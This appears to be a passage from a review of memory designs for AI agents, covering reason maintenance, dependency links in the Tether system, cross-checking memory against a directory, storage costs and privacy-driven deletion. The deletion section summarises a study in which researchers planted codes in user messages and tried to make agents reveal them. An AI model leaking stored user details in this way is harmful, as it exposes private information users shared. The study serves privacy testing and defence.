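| Record | What it rests on | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline is 12 March | Dana's remark to the user | Withdrawn |
| Visa processing takes ten working days | A web page | Unchanged |
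| Applying on 20 February leaves enough time | The deadline and the processing time | Withdrawn |
| The agent booked an appointment for 20 February | The booking confirmation; the reason for booking was that there was enough time | Still true, but needs review |
| The invoice is unpaid | The database | Unchanged |

Without these records, the agent would have to find the booking by searching, and "Visa appointment, 20 February" mentions neither Dana nor the deadline.

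The booking is an event, so withdrawing the reason for it doesn't cancel the appointment. The agent has to work out whether the appointment still makes sense. Ten working days from 20 February 2026 is 6 March, one day too late for the new deadline, so the agent should look for an earlier appointment. If Dana had changed the date to 19 March, the agent would have withdrawn the same conclusion, reached it again with the new date, and kept the booking.

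Systems before de Kleer's kept one consistent set of beliefs at a time. His labels each statement with the assumptions it depends on, so it can hold contradictory statements at the same time. This would help if Dana said 5 March and the organisers still said 12 March. The agent could keep both dates, work out what follows from each, and conclude that an appointment on 13 February would be early enough either way.

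### When nobody recorded the reasons

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* applies reason maintenance to agents that verify items such as software packages before publishing them. An item passes only if everything it depends on passes. Each verification requires a call to a checking service, so the agent remembers past results to save work. This can be dangerous. For example, if a user mentions that someone has revoked a signing key but doesn't mention the library that depends on it, the agent's memory still contains the note that the library passed.

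The proposed system, Tether, stores each result with a list of the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, a program follows these lists through the whole store. If anything a result depends on has failed, the program shows the result as unsettled, and the agent usually verifies it again.

In simulated conversations, an agent with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer verification calls than an agent that checked everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more calls than Tether.

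The model wasn't good at tracing the dependencies itself. When it relied on an outdated result and its notes didn't mention the failure, it published 645 of 657 items. Even when its input included a note about the failure, it published 199 of 318. Ordinary software can follow recorded links much more reliably.

However, a model still has to record the links. In the main tests, users stated what an item depended on in the same message that asked for verification, and the model recorded almost every link. When users gave this information in an earlier session, the agent published 9.4% of the items it should have held back, and when they gave it in a later session, it published 22.1%. Missing links explain nearly all of these errors. The agent wrongly published 1 of 370 items with complete links and 40 of 81 with a link missing.

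Weaker models also missed some of the failures. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was both the memory writer and the agent, it missed 30% of these items, partly because it hadn't recorded failures that users mentioned in passing.

All the dependencies in these conversations were explicit. In the trip example, however, the agent inferred that the visa plan depends on the deadline, so this isn't stated in any message. The best time to record the dependency is when the agent draws the conclusion, because both premises are in its input then and both may be gone after the next compaction.

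### Checking against a second source

The original message can show that a memory began as someone's claim, but checking whether the claim is true requires another source. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave the access-control agent an authoritative staff directory as well as its memory. The memory listed Alice as an admin, but the directory correctly listed her as a viewer. Three models each handled 30 requests correctly, with no wrong grants or needless escalations. When the memory and directory agreed, the agent granted the legitimate requests.

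The instruction to distrust its memory had made the agent escalate everything. With the directory available, the agent no longer needed that instruction. It followed the directory even when the false memory was stated as fact with no warning.

Kwon points out that the directory was designed to be reliable. An agent could have scored perfectly by ignoring its memory and reading only the directory. The test therefore shows that models follow an authoritative record over a note, but it doesn't show that they can weigh two imperfect sources. A real directory might still list Alice as an admin a week after she lost the role.

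Checking a memory against a second source can help even if that source is sometimes wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a yes-or-no claim in memory has an 80% chance of being right, and that a directory whose errors are independent of the memory's is right 95% of the time. The two agree 77% of the time, and when they agree they are right 98.7% of the time. When they disagree, the directory is right only 83% of the time. An agent that needs 90% confidence could act when the two agree and ask someone when they don't.

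This works only if the errors are independent. If the agent copied 12 March into the user's calendar, finding the date there later confirms nothing. The organisers' website would be an independent source for the deadline, unless Dana got the date from the same page.

### Storage and delay

The links take up little space. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, each one took about 80 bytes, and together they made up 11% of the store. Following them took less than a thousandth of a second per request. Writing them added more overhead, increasing the tokens used for memory writes by 21%.

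More elaborate systems need more computation to build their memories. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement in which Zep used over 600,000 tokens to process one long conversation, though the figure comes from Mem0, a competitor. Zep reports that it cut the cost of the model calls that build its memory by 40% in six months.

TierMem took more than five times as long per question as summaries alone, mostly because of the time spent reading the originals. That is a long wait in a chat but matters little before buying a non-refundable ticket. TierMem can also store what it finds. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same questions three times and stored the findings after each round, average token use fell by 39% and accuracy barely changed. Real users repeat their questions less exactly, so their token use would probably fall less.

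### Deleting what a user wants forgotten

The original record also contains details the summary left out, including some the user may want kept private. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues hid random codes in users' messages and tried to get the agent to reveal them. Agents built on two different models revealed about 70% of the codes when their memory held the original messages, and just under 30% when it held summaries of key facts. Using summaries lowered their accuracy on users' ordinary questions by only about 5 percentage points. Compaction therefore gives some privacy protection, part of which is lost if the originals are kept and the agent can read them freely.

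Deleting only the original isn't enough either. When Chen and colleagues deleted the original message but left the summary, the code was still recoverable in about 20% of cases, as often as when they deleted nothing. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, deleting the affected text everywhere, and replacing the code with a redaction marker each reduced this rate to zero. The tests used only 50 conversations and searched for exact codes. A real secret, such as an illness, could survive in a paraphrase that such a search would miss.

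Provenance links make deletion easier because they show which notes came from a given message. Zep removes a fact only when no remaining source supports it. If the user deletes the message about Dana, the deadline note disappears unless a letter from the organisers also supports it.

Zep acknowledges that when a user deletes a message, it doesn't rewrite the summary of any person or thing that other sources still mention, so a summary about Dana could still include something from the deleted message. It also acknowledges that a fact the message overturned stays overturned. A reason maintenance system would restore that fact if nothing else counted against it.

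Some designs also conflict with deletion. TierMem's pages are meant never to change, and WikiTrace keeps its runs unaltered so that agents can check lessons against them. A developer who must honour deletion requests would need an exception to these rules, and would have to decide what happens to actions that relied on the deleted message. For example, the visa appointment still exists after the user deletes the conversation about Dana. The agent could keep the booking and replace its reason with a marker such as "source deleted at the user's request". If someone later questioned the appointment, the agent couldn't explain why it chose that date, but it would know to ask the user instead of searching for a message that no longer exists.
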